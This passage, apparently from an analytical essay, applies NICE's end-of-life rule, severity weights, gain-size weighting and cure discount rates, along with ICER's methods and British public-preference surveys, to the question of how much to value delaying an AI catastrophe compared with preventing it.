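A stricter reading of the rule would have favoured short extensions more. The 2009 text refers to giving greater weight to "QALYs achieved in the later stages of terminal diseases". A cured patient's later years are not part of a terminal disease, so a committee could have left them unweighted. A one-year delay would then get a weight of 1.7 and prevention no extra weight, raising the credit ratio from 2.6% to about 4.3%. The lymphoma committee did not read the rule that way. Even if it had, cutting the risk from 10% to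 9.5% would still be worth more than the delay.

### The leukaemia case, and ex ante and ex post value

Tisagenlecleucel, a similar therapy for a form of leukaemia in patients up to the age of 25, failed to qualify in 2018. NICE's *Committee discussion* gives a median survival of 7.5 months on the main existing drug, and 13 weeks in a study used to represent chemotherapy. The models predicted that tisagenlecleucel would add more than eight years of life on average, so it easily met the condition on the length of the extension. It did not meet the condition on life expectancy, because about 15% of patients on the existing drug became long-term survivors.

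A few long-term survivors can raise mean survival a great deal. If 85% of patients die after eight months and the other 15% live for 40 years, the median is eight months but the mean is about six and a half years. The committee relied on the mean, which was well over 24 months in the models, but acknowledged considerable uncertainty. Walton, Sharif and Simmonds, who helped to review the company's evidence, say in *Tisagenlecleucel for the Treatment of Relapsed or Refractory B-cell Acute Lymphoblastic Leukaemia* (2019) that the committee debated the choice at length and that earlier appraisals had typically preferred the median.

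The choice mattered because the therapy cost more than £30,000 per QALY and would have needed the rule's extra credit. NICE did not recommend it for routine use, but did recommend it within the Cancer Drugs Fund, through which the NHS pays for promising drugs while it gathers more evidence. NICE later reconsidered the therapy in its *Recommendations*, taking the severity of the illness into account, and found its cost within the acceptable range.

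The committee valued the patients' prospects before anyone knew who would survive, which economists call ex ante valuation. On the existing drug, each child has roughly a 15% chance of a long life, which brings mean life expectancy to several years, too long for the rule to apply. Ex post valuation looks instead at what people gain in the outcome that occurs. Most of the children whom the new therapy saves would have died within months on the old drug, so on this view nearly all of its benefit goes to patients at the end of life, and the rule should apply.

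### The standard example

People facing an AI catastrophe are in a similar position to the children with leukaemia, but with the odds reversed. In the standard example, each person has a 90% chance of living 40 more years and a 10% chance of living one. That gives a mean of 36.1 more years, so they are not near the end of life. The table compares NICE's conditions with the example under both ways of valuing.

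| | NICE's condition | Ex ante | Ex post, if the catastrophe occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | Under 24 months | 36.1 years | 1 year |
| Gain from a one-year delay | At least 3 months | About 5 weeks | 1 year |
| Gain from full prevention | At least 3 months | 3.9 years | 39 years |

Ex ante, the population falls far short of qualifying, because its mean life expectancy would drop below 24 months only if the risk exceeded 38/39, or about 97%. For a 75-year-old with 12 healthy years left, the risk would still have to exceed 91%. The condition would be easier to meet if a committee used the median, as many did. The median, which is the length of life a person has an even chance of exceeding, stays at 40 years until the risk passes 50% and then drops to one year. On the median, the population would therefore qualify in the view of someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone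 next year, but not in the view of someone who puts the chance at 10%.

The one-year delay also fails the condition on the length of the extension. Under NICE's 2013 methods guide, the mean extension had to be at least three months, according to *Using 5 consecutive years of NICE guidance to describe the characteristics*. A 10% chance of one more year is a mean extension of about five weeks. The risk would have to be at least 25% for a one-year delay to reach three months. Full prevention meets the condition, with a mean extension of 3.9 years.

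The date matters too. If the catastrophe is more than two years away, everyone has more than 24 months to live, however likely it is. On a strict reading, even a certain catastrophe in ten years' time would earn no extra credit now. (Until 2016 a treatment also had to be for a small population, and 8.2 billion people is more than a million times the 7,000 that NICE first proposed.)

Ex post, by contrast, all the benefit of a delay or of prevention falls in the outcome where everyone has one year left, because neither helps anyone if no catastrophe was coming. In that outcome all 8.2 billion people meet the condition on life expectancy, and both measures add more than three months. At £50,000 per QALY with NICE's usual discounting, the delay is worth about £4,800 per person, up from £2,900 at £30,000. The value of prevention rises from about £63,000 to £105,000. The credit ratio is 4.6% at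 both prices, or 2.6% without discounting.

So the choice between ex ante and ex post affects how much a government should spend on AI risk in total, but not how it should divide that spending between delay and prevention. The ex post reading is also too broad an interpretation of NICE's rule. A driver saved by a seat belt would otherwise have died within minutes, and an elderly patient saved by a flu vaccine might have died within weeks. If the rule covered everyone who would have died soon without help, it would cover most of what medicine and public safety do to prevent sudden death. NICE meant it for groups of patients whom doctors could already identify as close to death.

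Even ex post, the three-month minimum excludes the shortest delays. If Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run moved a catastrophe back by six weeks, the gain would be too short to qualify, while prevention would still get the extra weight. Without the extra weight or discounting, a six-week delay is worth about 0.3% as much as prevention, but under the rule it would be worth less than 0.2% as much.

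## What changed when NICE moved to severity weights?

In January 2022 NICE replaced the end-of-life rule with QALY weights that depend on how much health patients lose to their illness. To get extra weight, a treatment no longer has to extend life or be for patients close to death. But a cure still gets the same weight as an extension of a few months for the same patients, so the credit ratio in the standard example does not change.

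### Why NICE changed the rule

The end-of-life rule gave no extra weight to treatments for someone facing forty years of severe disability. When NICE reviewed its methods, it found limited evidence that society puts extra value on extending life near its end, and better evidence that people give priority to severe illness, including illness that mainly harms quality of life. According to NICE's *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024), the people and companies who answered two public consultations broadly supported weighting by severity. They thought it was fairer than the old rule because it would cover severe diseases other than terminal cancer.

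### How NICE measures severity

NICE measures severity by the QALY shortfall, which is the future health that patients lose to their illness under current care. The absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs lost. The proportional shortfall is that number divided by the QALYs that healthy people of the same age and sex can expect.

Allan Wailoo, a health economist at the University of Sheffield, directs the Decision Support Unit, which NICE funds to advise it on methods. His *Technical Support Document 23* (Wailoo, 2024) gives the example of patients aged 20 whose illness halves their quality of life and kills them at 70. They can expect 50 years at a utility of 0.5, or 25 QALYs. Healthy people of the same age are assumed to live to 80 in full health, which gives them 60 QALYs. The absolute shortfall is the 35 QALYs the patients lose, and the proportional shortfall is 35 divided by 60, or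 0.58.

Wailoo leaves out discounting to keep the example simple, but NICE discounts both totals at its usual rate. With discounting, the healthy total falls to 25.8 QALYs and the patients' total to 12.1, so the absolute shortfall is 13.7 QALYs and the proportional shortfall is 0.53. NICE converts these figures into weights as follows.

| QALY weight | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
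|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 12 QALYs | Less than 0.85 |
| 1.2 | 12 to 18 QALYs | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| 1.7 | At least 18 QALYs | At least 0.95 |

When the two measures give different weights, the higher one applies. The 20-year-olds therefore get a weight of 1.2, because of their absolute shortfall. Without discounting, they would have got 1.7.

Older patients have fewer years to lose, so they depend on the proportional measure. In another of Wailoo's examples, the patients have an average age of 62 and can expect 6.03 discounted QALYs, against 11.96 for healthy people. The shortfall is 5.93 QALYs, or 0.50 of the total, so they get no extra weight. Even if they died immediately, they would lose fewer than the 12 QALYs that the absolute measure requires. They would need to expect less than about 1.8 QALYs under current care to get a weight of 1.2, and less than 0.6 to get 1.7.

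Two 62-year-old patients who both met the old rule's life-expectancy condition can now get different weights. A patient with six months left at a utility of 0.6 has 0.3 QALYs to come and gets a weight of 1.7. A patient with eighteen months left at the same utility has 0.9 QALYs to come and gets a weight of 1.2.

Committees base the weight on what patients can expect without the new treatment, then multiply the QALYs that the treatment adds by that weight. They ignore any ill health that patients have already suffered. They also use the average for the whole group, but this no longer rules out patients like the children with leukaemia, whose average life expectancy was too long for the old rule. In the rough illustration given earlier, patients on the existing drug would average about 3.9 discounted QALYs. A healthy five-year-old can expect more than 24, so the shortfall is over 20 QALYs and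 receives the highest weight.

### Why the new rule had to cost no more than the old one

NICE chose the cut-offs and weights to keep the average QALY weight nearly the same as in its past decisions. Across 364 decisions from appraisals published between April 2011 and November 2019, the average under the end-of-life rule was 1.125. The combination NICE chose gives 1.119.

NICE calls this approach "opportunity cost neutral". More generous weights would have displaced more care for other patients. NICE also cannot make a change that raises costs without the health department's agreement.

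The budget therefore determined how much extra credit there was to share out, and other combinations of weights could have given the same average. The figures of 1.2 and 1.7 do not measure how much more the public values health gains for severely ill people. When the rule came in, the Office of Health Economics, a British research organisation, welcomed the broader definition of severity but pointed out that there was little evidence the weights matched society's preferences, a criticism that also applied to the old rule. NICE called the design pragmatic and promised more research.

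The method also counts every decision equally, whether a drug is for a few hundred patients or many thousands, so the average weight could stay the same while the total cost to the NHS rose or fell. NICE could calculate a shortfall for only 64% of the decisions it reviewed from those years, often because the published documents did not give the QALYs that patients could expect on current care.

### What happened in use

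By late 2023 NICE's monitoring had shown that committees were using the 1.2 weight less often than expected. NICE asked the Decision Support Unit to investigate. In *Severity Weights in NICE Technology Appraisals*, Wailoo (2024) compared 68 decisions made under the new rule with 464 older ones, using the weights that the new rule would have given the older decisions. NICE then added decisions up to July 2024, which brought the number made under the new rule to 91.

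| | Older decisions, estimated (464) | New decisions to March 2024 (68) | New decisions to July 2024 (91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra weight | 62.5% | 70.6% | 64.8% |
| Weight of 1.2 | 29.3% | 20.6% | 24.2% |
| Weight of 1.7 | 8.2% | 8.8% | 11.0% |
| Average weight | 1.116 | 1.103 | 1.125 |

The differences in overall weights between the old and new decisions are small enough to be due to chance. Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, conclude from the larger set that the change has been approximately cost-neutral. NICE paid for the research and employs four of the six authors, but the team had access to confidential figures that outside critics lack.

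The drug industry's trade body, ABPI, disagreed. It counted each appraisal once, whereas NICE counts each decision that a committee makes about a different group of patients within an appraisal. When NICE tried counting by appraisal, the average weight fell from 1.157 under the old rule to 1.102 under the new one. NICE defends its method by saying that it designed the weights using decisions, and that ABPI relied on companies' submissions, which covered about three-quarters of eligible appraisals.

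Another comparison supports the industry. NICE staff judged that 22 of the 91 new decisions would have met the old end-of-life conditions, which would have given an average weight of 1.169 instead of 1.125. On that estimate, the drugs received about a quarter less extra credit than they would have under the old rule. NICE thinks 1.169 is probably too high, because its staff tried not to miss any drug that might have qualified. The figure also assumes that all 22 would have received the full weight of 1.7, though qualifying drugs did not always receive it.

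NICE has kept the average weight close to its historical level, as it intended, but the new rule is probably less generous to the present mix of drugs than the old one would have been. There have been too few decisions to be sure. NICE estimates that it would need over 400 new ones to detect a difference of 0.05 in the average weight.

### Who gained and who lost

Patients near the end of life lost some of their advantage. Under the new weights, 58 of the 81 older decisions that met the end-of-life conditions would have dropped to a weight of 1.2, and seven would have lost all extra weight. The average across all 81 would have been 1.28. Among the 22 similar new decisions, 14 received a weight of 1.2 and seven received 1.7. The other, on a lung cancer treatment, received no extra weight, but NICE still recommended the treatment.

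At the £30,000 limit that applied in 2022, a drug with a weight of 1.2 could cost up to £36,000 per QALY, compared with about £50,000 under the end-of-life rule. The present limit of £35,000 raises that to £42,000, still below the end-of-life figure. A drug with a weight of 1.7 can now cost up to £59,500.

The best-known dispute was over Enhertu, a drug for advanced breast cancer. The committee gave it the lower severity weight, and NICE still refused it because it would have cost the NHS too much for its benefit. NICE argues that the old rule would not necessarily have given Enhertu more weight, since committees did not always use the maximum. Pharmaphorum's *NICE finally backs Enhertu for HER2-low breast cancer* (2026) reports that in September 2026 NICE accepted the drug for the patients it had turned down, those with HER2-low breast cancer.

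Lower weights do not seem to have led to more refusals. NICE recommended 20 of the 22 drugs that would have met the old conditions. Its approval rate for advanced cancer drugs rose from 69% before the change to 81% after. But other things, such as the prices companies offered, may also have changed, so the rise does not show that the new rule helped.

Patients with severe illnesses that are not immediately fatal benefited. Of the 69 new decisions that would have failed the end-of-life criteria, 11 received extra weight, for illnesses including cystic fibrosis, hepatitis D, leukaemia and glioma, a type of brain tumour. Most of the benefit still went to cancer patients at first. In the year to May 2024, 13 of the 14 appraisals in which a committee applied a severity weight were for cancer, according to the consultancy LCP (2024).

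Children and young adults gained too. The end-of-life rule applied almost exclusively to patients over 40. Under the new rule, a loss of 18 discounted QALYs qualifies for extra weight, and only young people can easily lose that many. The patients in the nine earlier decisions that reached that level had an average age of 10. But these cases are rare. Of the 20 decisions that received extra weight up to March 2024, 16 qualified through proportional shortfall alone.

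### Where the review stands in 2026

NICE's board decided in September 2024 to leave the weights unchanged. It will investigate if the average weight falls below 1.10 for two quarters in a row. *What is the impact of EQ-5D-5L vs 3L on NICE Severity Weights?* (Wailoo, Biz and Hernández Alava, 2026) reports the latest published average, 1.116. ABPI's *UK missing opportunity to unlock medicines for severe conditions* repeats the complaint that some treatments now get less credit than they would have under the end-of-life rule. NICE does not dispute this, and accepts it as a consequence of spreading the same total credit more widely.

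According to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026), the main phase of the large survey of public preferences that NICE promised began in January 2026, and the final report should appear by the end of 2027. After consulting members of the public in a smaller exercise, NICE recommended that the survey examine whether weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.7 are in line with public values. An industry-funded study has already suggested that the public's concern starts at much lower shortfalls than NICE's cut-offs.

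NICE has also changed how it measures quality of life, which may matter more for life-prolonging drugs. On 27 August 2026 it adopted new values for the EQ-5D questionnaire (Lamb 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*). The new values place most states of poor health closer to full health, so an extra month lived in poor health counts for more and relieving poor health counts for less.

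NICE reports that the median cost per QALY in a sample of past appraisals fell by 12% for cancer drugs. It rose by 59% for drugs that treat other conditions without extending life, though that figure comes from only 11 estimates. Wailoo and his co-authors found that the new values would have changed the severity weight in only one of 39 decisions. The change makes no difference in the standard example, where everyone is in full health.

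### Shortfall in the Netherlands and Norway

The Netherlands measures severity only by proportional shortfall, and Norway only by absolute shortfall. According to OHE, the highest Dutch category begins at a proportional shortfall of 0.70, and the highest Norwegian category at an absolute shortfall of 20 undiscounted QALYs. NICE's highest category begins at a proportional shortfall of 0.95 or an absolute shortfall of 18 discounted QALYs.

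The choice of measure matters a lot for the 20-year-olds in Wailoo's example. Their undiscounted loss of 35 QALYs puts them in Norway's highest category. Their proportional loss is 0.58 before discounting and 0.53 after it, which is below the highest Dutch category and too low for any extra weight on NICE's proportional measure. An elderly patient who is about to die has a high proportional shortfall but a low absolute one. NICE uses whichever measure gives the higher weight, so it doesn't have to choose between the young and the old, but it has to set both cut-offs high to stay within the budget.

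### The standard example

In the standard example, each person can expect 22.1 discounted QALYs if no catastrophe occurs, and 1 if it comes a year from now. With a 10% chance of losing 21.1 QALYs, the ex ante shortfall is 2.1 QALYs in absolute terms and about 0.10 in proportional terms, both far below the thresholds for extra weight. The table shows how high the risk would have to be to reach them for people with different numbers of healthy years left.

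| Healthy years left | Shortfall at a 10% risk | Risk needed for a weight of 1.2 | Risk needed for a weight of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (a child) | 2.6 QALYs | 46% | 69% |
| 40 (standard example) | 2.1 QALYs | 57% | 85% |
| 12 (a person of 75) | 0.9 QALYs | 94% | Not possible |

In the standard example, the absolute shortfall determines the weight, because the proportional shortfall does not reach 0.85 until the risk is 89%. The severity weights are easier to qualify for than the end-of-life rule, which required a risk of about 97%. Someone who thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone next year could claim a weight of 1.2. Using the Norwegian or Dutch system instead would not make much difference. The highest category would require a risk of just over 51% in Norway and about 72% in the Netherlands.

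Ex post, if the catastrophe occurs, each person loses 21.1 QALYs, or 95.5% of the total, and qualifies for a severity weight of 1.7 on both measures. In a real population the weight would vary with age. People with 30 or more healthy years left would get 1.7, those with 8 to 29 would get 1.2, and the oldest would get no extra weight.

The ex ante reading fits the rule better because NICE calculates the shortfall as an average over the whole group of patients who might receive a treatment, including those who would have done well without it. For a measure against AI risk, that group is everyone alive, and the average would include the nine out of ten possible futures without a catastrophe. NICE is still considering whether to apply severity weights to treatments that stop a condition from becoming severe. If it did, a person at modest risk of a terrible illness might count as severely ill,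 and the ex post reading would become easier to defend.

If the severity rule is meant to help the people who lose most, it could reasonably cover people killed in a catastrophe, however unlikely their deaths were beforehand. But, as with the end-of-life rule, this reading would also cover most sudden deaths, and NICE intends the weights for exceptional cases.

On either reading, a one-year delay and full prevention get the same weight because both help the same people, so the weight does not change the credit ratio. On the ex post reading, at a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, the weight of 1.7 would raise the value of the delay to £4,100 to £5,700 per person and the value of prevention to £90,000 to £126,000.

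The weights can depend on the order in which a government acts. Severity is measured under current care, so once a new drug becomes standard, the next drug for the same patients faces a smaller shortfall. Ex post, a catastrophe gets a weight of 1.7 if it is up to four years away, 1.2 if it is five to twelve years away, and no extra weight beyond that. If a government first secured a four-year delay of a catastrophe one year away, preventing it would then get a weight of only 1.2. Prevention would have got 1.7 if the government had considered it first, although the danger and the people at risk are the same.

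## Which rules favour cures instead?

NICE has two rules that give a large health gain more than its proportional share of credit. One raises the QALY weight as the gain gets bigger, and the other discounts the later years of a cure less heavily. Both work against extra credit for short extensions. In the standard example, the first would lower the credit ratio to about 0.9% and the second to about 3.3%. Both are exceptions to NICE's normal method, and the best-known American institute that appraises drugs considered special credit for cures but rejected it.

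### A weight that grows with the gain

NICE runs a separate programme for treatments for very rare diseases, called highly specialised technologies, in which it normally accepts costs of up to £100,000 per QALY. It also weights QALYs by how many each patient gains over a lifetime compared with current care. The weight is 1 for gains of 10 QALYs or less and 3 for gains of 30 or more, and it rises in equal steps in between. NICE asks for compelling evidence of significant gains before a committee uses the weight. It adds no severity weight, because the programme already selects for severe conditions.

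Between 10 and 30 QALYs, the weight is the gain divided by 10, so the value of a treatment rises with the square of the gain. The NHS would pay up to £1 million per patient for a treatment that adds 10 QALYs, £4 million for one that adds 20 and £9 million for one that adds 30. Above 30 QALYs the weight stops rising, so going from 30 to 31 adds only £300,000 to the acceptable price, compared with £590,000 for going from 29 to 30.

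BioCentury's *NICE updates appraisal policies* (2017) reports that NICE introduced the scale in place of a fixed limit of £100,000 it had proposed earlier. NICE recommends some treatments that reduce the population's total health, and defends this with "an ethical and moral rationale" for valuing certain gains more. Thirty extra years can give one child an education, a career and a family, while the same thirty years divided among 120 patients would give each of them three months. Someone who thinks the child's gain is the greater good has a reason to give larger individual gains more weight, even though the totals are equal.

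*NICE's new methods* argues that the public does not share this view, citing research that found no public support for weighting by the size of the gain. The rarity of a disease does not justify the higher limit either, since NICE itself has accepted that there is no case for weighting by rarity. Another objection is that NICE weights the gains of patients who get the new treatment but not the losses of patients whose care is displaced to fund it, some of whom may be just as ill. At £300,000 per QALY, each QALY that the NHS buys displaces 9 to 12 QALYs elsewhere if a QALY there costs £25,000 to £35,000, and about 23 at Claxton and colleagues' estimate, so a weight of 3 covers only part of the loss.

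### A lower discount rate for cures

Because discounting reduces the value of a cure far more than that of a short extension, NICE's committees may consider a rate of 1.5% a year for both costs and health, instead of the usual 3.5%, if a treatment meets three conditions:

- Without it, the patients would die or have a very severely impaired life.
- It will probably restore them to full or nearly full health.
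- The benefits will probably last for a very long time.

The committee must also find it highly plausible that the benefits will last, and be satisfied that the model or a commercial deal with the company accounts for money the NHS could not recover. For a cure that gives a young adult forty healthy years, the lower rate raises the most the NHS would normally pay from about £770,000 to £1.06 million.

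The rule began with mifamurtide, a drug for osteosarcoma, a bone cancer that affects children and young adults. NICE's *Mifamurtide for the treatment of osteosarcoma* (2011) describes a trial of 678 patients with a median follow-up of about eight years. Survival was 78% with mifamurtide plus chemotherapy and 71% with chemotherapy alone. A full course cost £114,000 at list price, all in the first year, while the economic model included benefits over 60 years.

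The result therefore depended heavily on the discount rate for health. The table shows the cost per QALY at each rate, as estimated by the manufacturer and by the independent group that reviewed its evidence. Costs are discounted at 3.5% throughout.

| Discount rate for health | Manufacturer | Independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | £56,677 | Probably above £60,000 |
| 1.5% | £36,076 | £54,334 |
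| 0% | £23,831 | £36,893 |

NICE at first resisted recommending mifamurtide, even after the manufacturer, Takeda, offered the first seven doses free, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UK watchdog changes mind to back bone cancer drug* (2011). NICE's board then clarified how committees should discount such long-lasting benefits, Takeda offered a better deal, and the committee recommended the drug. Raftery's post on the BMJ's website, *NICE* (2014), says NICE would have rejected mifamurtide at a discount rate of 3.5%. Even at the lower rate, the cost remained above the normal range.

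The reason Andrew Dillon gave as NICE's chief executive, quoted in Pharmafile, was that for the small number of patients who benefit, the gains last for the rest of their lives, "effectively being a cure". This is an ex post argument. Most trial patients would have survived without mifamurtide, some died despite it, and the drug saved about seven in every hundred. Averaged over everyone treated, the gain in the manufacturer's first model was only about 1.3 QALYs. In the leukaemia case seven years later, by contrast, the committee looked at the whole group's average prospects and so refused the therapy the end-of-life credit.

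NICE's original rule discounted health at 1.5% and costs at 3.5%, for benefits that would last "normally at least 30 years". Each year that NICE put off a programme would reduce the programme's discounted costs by more than its discounted benefits, making it appear about 2% cheaper per QALY. In 2013 NICE switched to a single lower rate for both, but Paulden and O'Mahony, in *The 2013 Revision to NICE's Discounting Guidelines*, argue that NICE still had no justification for applying that rate only in selected cases.

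Their objection is strong. A year of health in 2060 should have the same value today whether it comes from a cure or a daily treatment. Applying a lower rate only to long benefits also creates a sharp jump in value. Under the 30-year guideline, a treatment that gave a patient 29 healthy years, starting a year from now, would count for 18.0 QALYs at 3.5%. One more year would qualify it for the lower rate and raise the total to 24.0. Few people over 60 can expect to gain 30 years, so the rule also favours the young, and Paulden and O'Mahony (2013), in *Why the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence's New Guidance*, warn that it leaves room for age discrimination. *NICE’s Selective Application of Differential Discounting* calls the original rule ambiguous, inconsistent and unjustified. NICE no longer specifies 30 years, which removes the fixed jump but leaves committees to decide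 how long a benefit must last to qualify.

Committees seldom grant the lower rate. In *Determinants of the Acceptance of the NICE Non-Reference Case 1.5% Discount Rate*, Maloney and Afentou found 14 technology appraisals between January 2007 and March 2026 whose final guidance mentioned it. Only four met the conditions, and most of those concerned children or extremely rare diseases. Committees refused the others because the evidence of lasting benefit was too uncertain, the disease had already done irreversible damage, or the company wanted different rates for costs and health. ABPI counted 19 topics in which companies asked for this rate or for some other departure from the standard method, and reports that no committee fully granted the request.

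The appraisal route matters too. *Too Advanced for STA, Too Common for HST?* reviewed appraisals of gene therapies and found that committees used a 1.5% discount rate in two of six under the programme for very rare diseases and in none of 11 under the standard process. However, refusal of the 1.5% rate seldom kept a treatment out of the NHS. NICE recommended 13 of Maloney and Afentou's 14 treatments.

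NICE could also have ended the special treatment by using 1.5% for everything, a change supported by evidence from its own review of methods. O'Mahony and colleagues note that a lower general rate might require a lower threshold. Together, these changes would favour treatments with long-lasting benefits over short extensions of life, without anyone having to decide which treatments count as cures. *Systematic review on the appropriate discounting rates for the economic evaluation* finds no solid evidence for a separate discounting rule for gene therapies, although the rate can determine whether they appear cost-effective.

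### How an American institute values possible cures

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a non-profit in Boston, assesses what new treatments are worth but has no power over what American insurers buy. After a year of joint work with NICE and Canada's drug-assessment agency, ICER (2019) announced special methods for assessing potential cures, though neither of those agencies adopted them.

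ICER's *Adapted Value Assessment Methods for High-Impact “Single and Short-Term Therapies” (SSTs)* (2022) covers therapies that patients take once, or for less than a year, and that could bring large, lifelong benefits. A drug that eradicates a disease but requires years of treatment does not qualify. Insurers pay the full price of a one-off therapy at the start, when trials have followed patients for only a few years, so they may pay for an effect that later wears off.

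ICER mostly deals with this by modelling the uncertainty. Its standard model for these therapies assumes that the treatment cures a proportion of patients and leaves the rest at risk. Survival data support this model when deaths level off after a while instead of continuing at a steady rate. ICER then adds an optimistic and a conservative scenario, which usually differ in how long the benefit lasts. It doesn't require the optimistic scenario to assume a perfect cure for everyone, or the conservative one to assume that the benefit ends with the trial.

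When the price is known, ICER also calculates how long the benefit would have to last to justify it. Suppose a one-off therapy costs $2 million and, for as long as it works, gives full health to patients who would otherwise die. At $150,000 per QALY and ICER's discount rate of 3%, it would have to work for about 17 years. Doctors and insurers can then judge whether 17 years is plausible, which is easier than judging a price.

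ICER discounts cures at the same 3% rate as everything else, having found no convincing reason to treat them differently. It also decided not to raise the value of cures for benefits that QALYs may miss, such as hope. One of its reasons, which also applies to NICE's weights, is that every proposed addition would raise the value of some treatments without lowering the value of any others, so the threshold would have to fall by an unknown amount to compensate. ICER's committees vote on some of these benefits instead. ICER's *Value Assessment Framework* (2023) also rules out any special weight for the size of the gain or the severity of the illness, even in extremely rare diseases.

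In one respect, ICER may credit cures with less than the usual method would. A cure can save the health system decades of treatment costs, and the usual method adds all of those savings to the price the cure can justify. For one severe form of haemophilia, that price came to more than $80 million per patient. ICER therefore also calculates the result with half of the savings credited to the cure, and with the savings capped at $150,000 a year.

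Suppose a cure replaces a drug that costs $500,000 a year for forty years. After discounting, the savings add about $11.9 million to the cure's justifiable price under the usual method, $6.0 million if the health system keeps half, and $3.6 million under the cap. ICER admits that the equal split is arbitrary. It uses these results to guide its recommended price only if the savings make up much of the cure's value and the older drug may itself have been overpriced.

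Many of the people ICER consulted denied that high prices for cures were a problem. The National Pharmaceutical Council's *Concerns Raised About ICER’s Adapted Value Assessment Methods* objects to efforts to put a price on curative treatments and stresses that patients must be able to get them. The concern about access is reasonable, but a buyer must still decide what it will pay.

### The standard example

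NICE's scale for very rare diseases applies to small groups of patients, and an AI catastrophe would affect everyone alive, so only the scale's shape can carry over. Ex post, if the catastrophe occurs, full prevention gives each person 39 more years. At a weight of 3, that is worth 117 weighted years. A one-year delay gives one year with a weight of 1. The credit ratio falls from 1/39 to 1/117, or about 0.9%, so the delay is worth as much as cutting the risk from 10% to 9.91%.

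The scale changes nothing ex ante, because each person's expected gain of 3.9 QALYs is far below the 10 at which the weight begins to rise. The table shows how the scale would affect the ratio ex post for people with different numbers of healthy years left, and how high the risk to them would have to be before prevention received any extra weight ex ante.

| Healthy years left | Credit ratio, unweighted | Credit ratio, weighted ex post | Risk above which the weight rises ex ante |
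|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (a child) | 1.4% | 0.5% | 14% |
| 40 (standard example) | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26% |
| 12 (a person of 75) | 9.1% | 8.3% | 91% |

The ex ante reading is closer to NICE's practice, because NICE's scale uses the average gain per patient. A committee that followed the rule would therefore not reach 0.9%, which shows how far the idea behind the weight could go.

The scale also makes the value of a long delay depend on how governments obtain it. Ex post, one agreement that delayed the catastrophe by 20 years would get a weight of 2 and count as 40 weighted years, or 34% of the value of prevention. Two successive ten-year agreements would each get a weight of 1 and together count as 20 weighted years, or 17%, although people would live just as long.

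The case for applying NICE's lower discount rate of 1.5% is stronger. Ex post, prevention meets all three conditions for it, since everyone would otherwise die and would instead live in full health for another 39 years. A one-year delay fails the third condition, that the benefit lasts a very long time, so it is still discounted at 3.5%. Prevention is then worth 2.94 years per person instead of 2.11, while the delay stays at 0.097. This lowers the credit ratio from 4.6% to about 3.3%.

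NICE accepted the lower rate for mifamurtide because of what the drug did for the few patients it saved, even though about seven in ten patients in the trial survived without it. The requirement that people "would otherwise die" therefore may not rule out the standard example, in which nine out of ten people would survive without any help. The requirement that the benefits will very probably last is a more serious obstacle. Committees have refused the rate to therapies backed by several years of patient data, and no comparable evidence exists for a safeguard against advanced AI. If a committee accepted both the lower rate and the ex post weight, the ratio would be about 1.1%.

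ICER's method gives no special credit to either delay or prevention. With everything discounted at 3%, a one-year delay is worth about 4.3% as much as full prevention. ICER also asks how long a cure lasts, which is more useful here than any of the weights, because a safeguard that holds for ten years and then fails only postpones the catastrophe by ten years. If a safeguard has an even chance of working permanently, and otherwise delays the catastrophe by one year, then without discounting it is worth 20 years to each person if the catastrophe would otherwise have happened, about half as much as full prevention. A guaranteed one-year delay is then worth 5% as much as the safeguard. If the chance of permanent success is only one in ten, the safeguard is worth 4.8 years, and the delay is worth 21% as much.

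## What do members of the public prefer?

Surveys give little support to NICE's old end-of-life rule. In large British surveys, most people do not favour a patient who is closer to death over another patient who would gain the same amount of time. However, surveys suggest that people value a short gain at more than its proportional share of a long one. That would raise the credit ratio, perhaps to about 5%, but the evidence for this figure is limited and comes from questions about patients, not about a danger to everyone at once.

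Extra weight for people near death, as in NICE's end-of-life rule, would apply equally to delaying a catastrophe and preventing it, so only people's views about the size of gains matter for the credit ratio.

### Do people favour patients who are close to death?

Shah, Tsuchiya and Wailoo (2018), in *Valuing health at the end of life*, reviewed 23 studies published between 2000 and 2017. Eight supported extra weight for health gains near the end of life, 11 did not, and four had mixed results. Most of the researchers asked people which imaginary patients a health service should treat if it could not afford to treat them all. Some used a person trade-off, in which people say how many patients of one kind they would have to help for it to be as good as helping one of another kind. In four studies, researchers asked people what they would pay out of their own pockets.

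Whether people favour patients near death depends on how long the other patients have left. In one study in the review, Linley and Hughes asked people to divide money between patients with 18 months to live and patients with 60 months. About two-thirds did not give more to the patients with 18 months, and an equal split was the most popular answer. Dolan and Cookson asked people whether to give ten more years of life to patients with 10 years left or to patients with 30. Half chose the patients with 10 years, 2% chose those with 30, and the rest had no preference. People may see patients with 60 months left as dying too, which would explain why an equal split was the most popular answer in Linley and Hughes's study.

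Koonal Shah, the review's lead author, also ran four studies with 6,441 people in total. The first two were small and found some support for favouring dying patients. OHE's *Valuing Health at the End of Life* describes the first, which involved 21 staff and students at the University of Sheffield. In the second, with about 50 people, most chose to give six more months to a patient with one year left rather than to one with ten years left.

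The two large studies did not find this. *Valuing health at the end of life* (Shah, Tsuchiya and Wailoo, 2015) reports an experiment in which 3,969 adults in England and Wales each made ten choices between two patients. The patients had between three months and five years to live, and the treatments offered up to a year of extra life, better quality of life, or both. The size of the gain influenced choices far more than how long the patients had left. In the few pairs where both patients would gain the same amount and one was worse off in both life expectancy and quality of life, people chose the better-off patient 66% of the time.

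In their statistical model, meeting NICE's end-of-life conditions (less than two years to live and a gain of at least three months) made a treatment more attractive by about as much as two extra months in full health would. This premium adds roughly 60% to the value of a three-month extension but only 16% to the value of a one-year extension. The premium for short life expectancy alone was small and not statistically significant. People therefore seem to have favoured these treatments because they gave at least three more months, not because the patients were close to death.

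In *Valuing health at the end of life*, Shah, Tsuchiya and Wailoo (2019) surveyed 2,401 British adults for NICE. In one question, respondents chose whether to give one more year of life to a 49-year-old or a 45-year-old, both of whom would otherwise die at 50. They split almost evenly, with 32% choosing the 49-year-old, 33% choosing the 45-year-old, and 35% giving them equal priority. When the older patient was instead 69 and would die at 70, only 14% chose that patient and 60% chose the 45-year-old. Only 31 respondents made choices that matched NICE's rule throughout.

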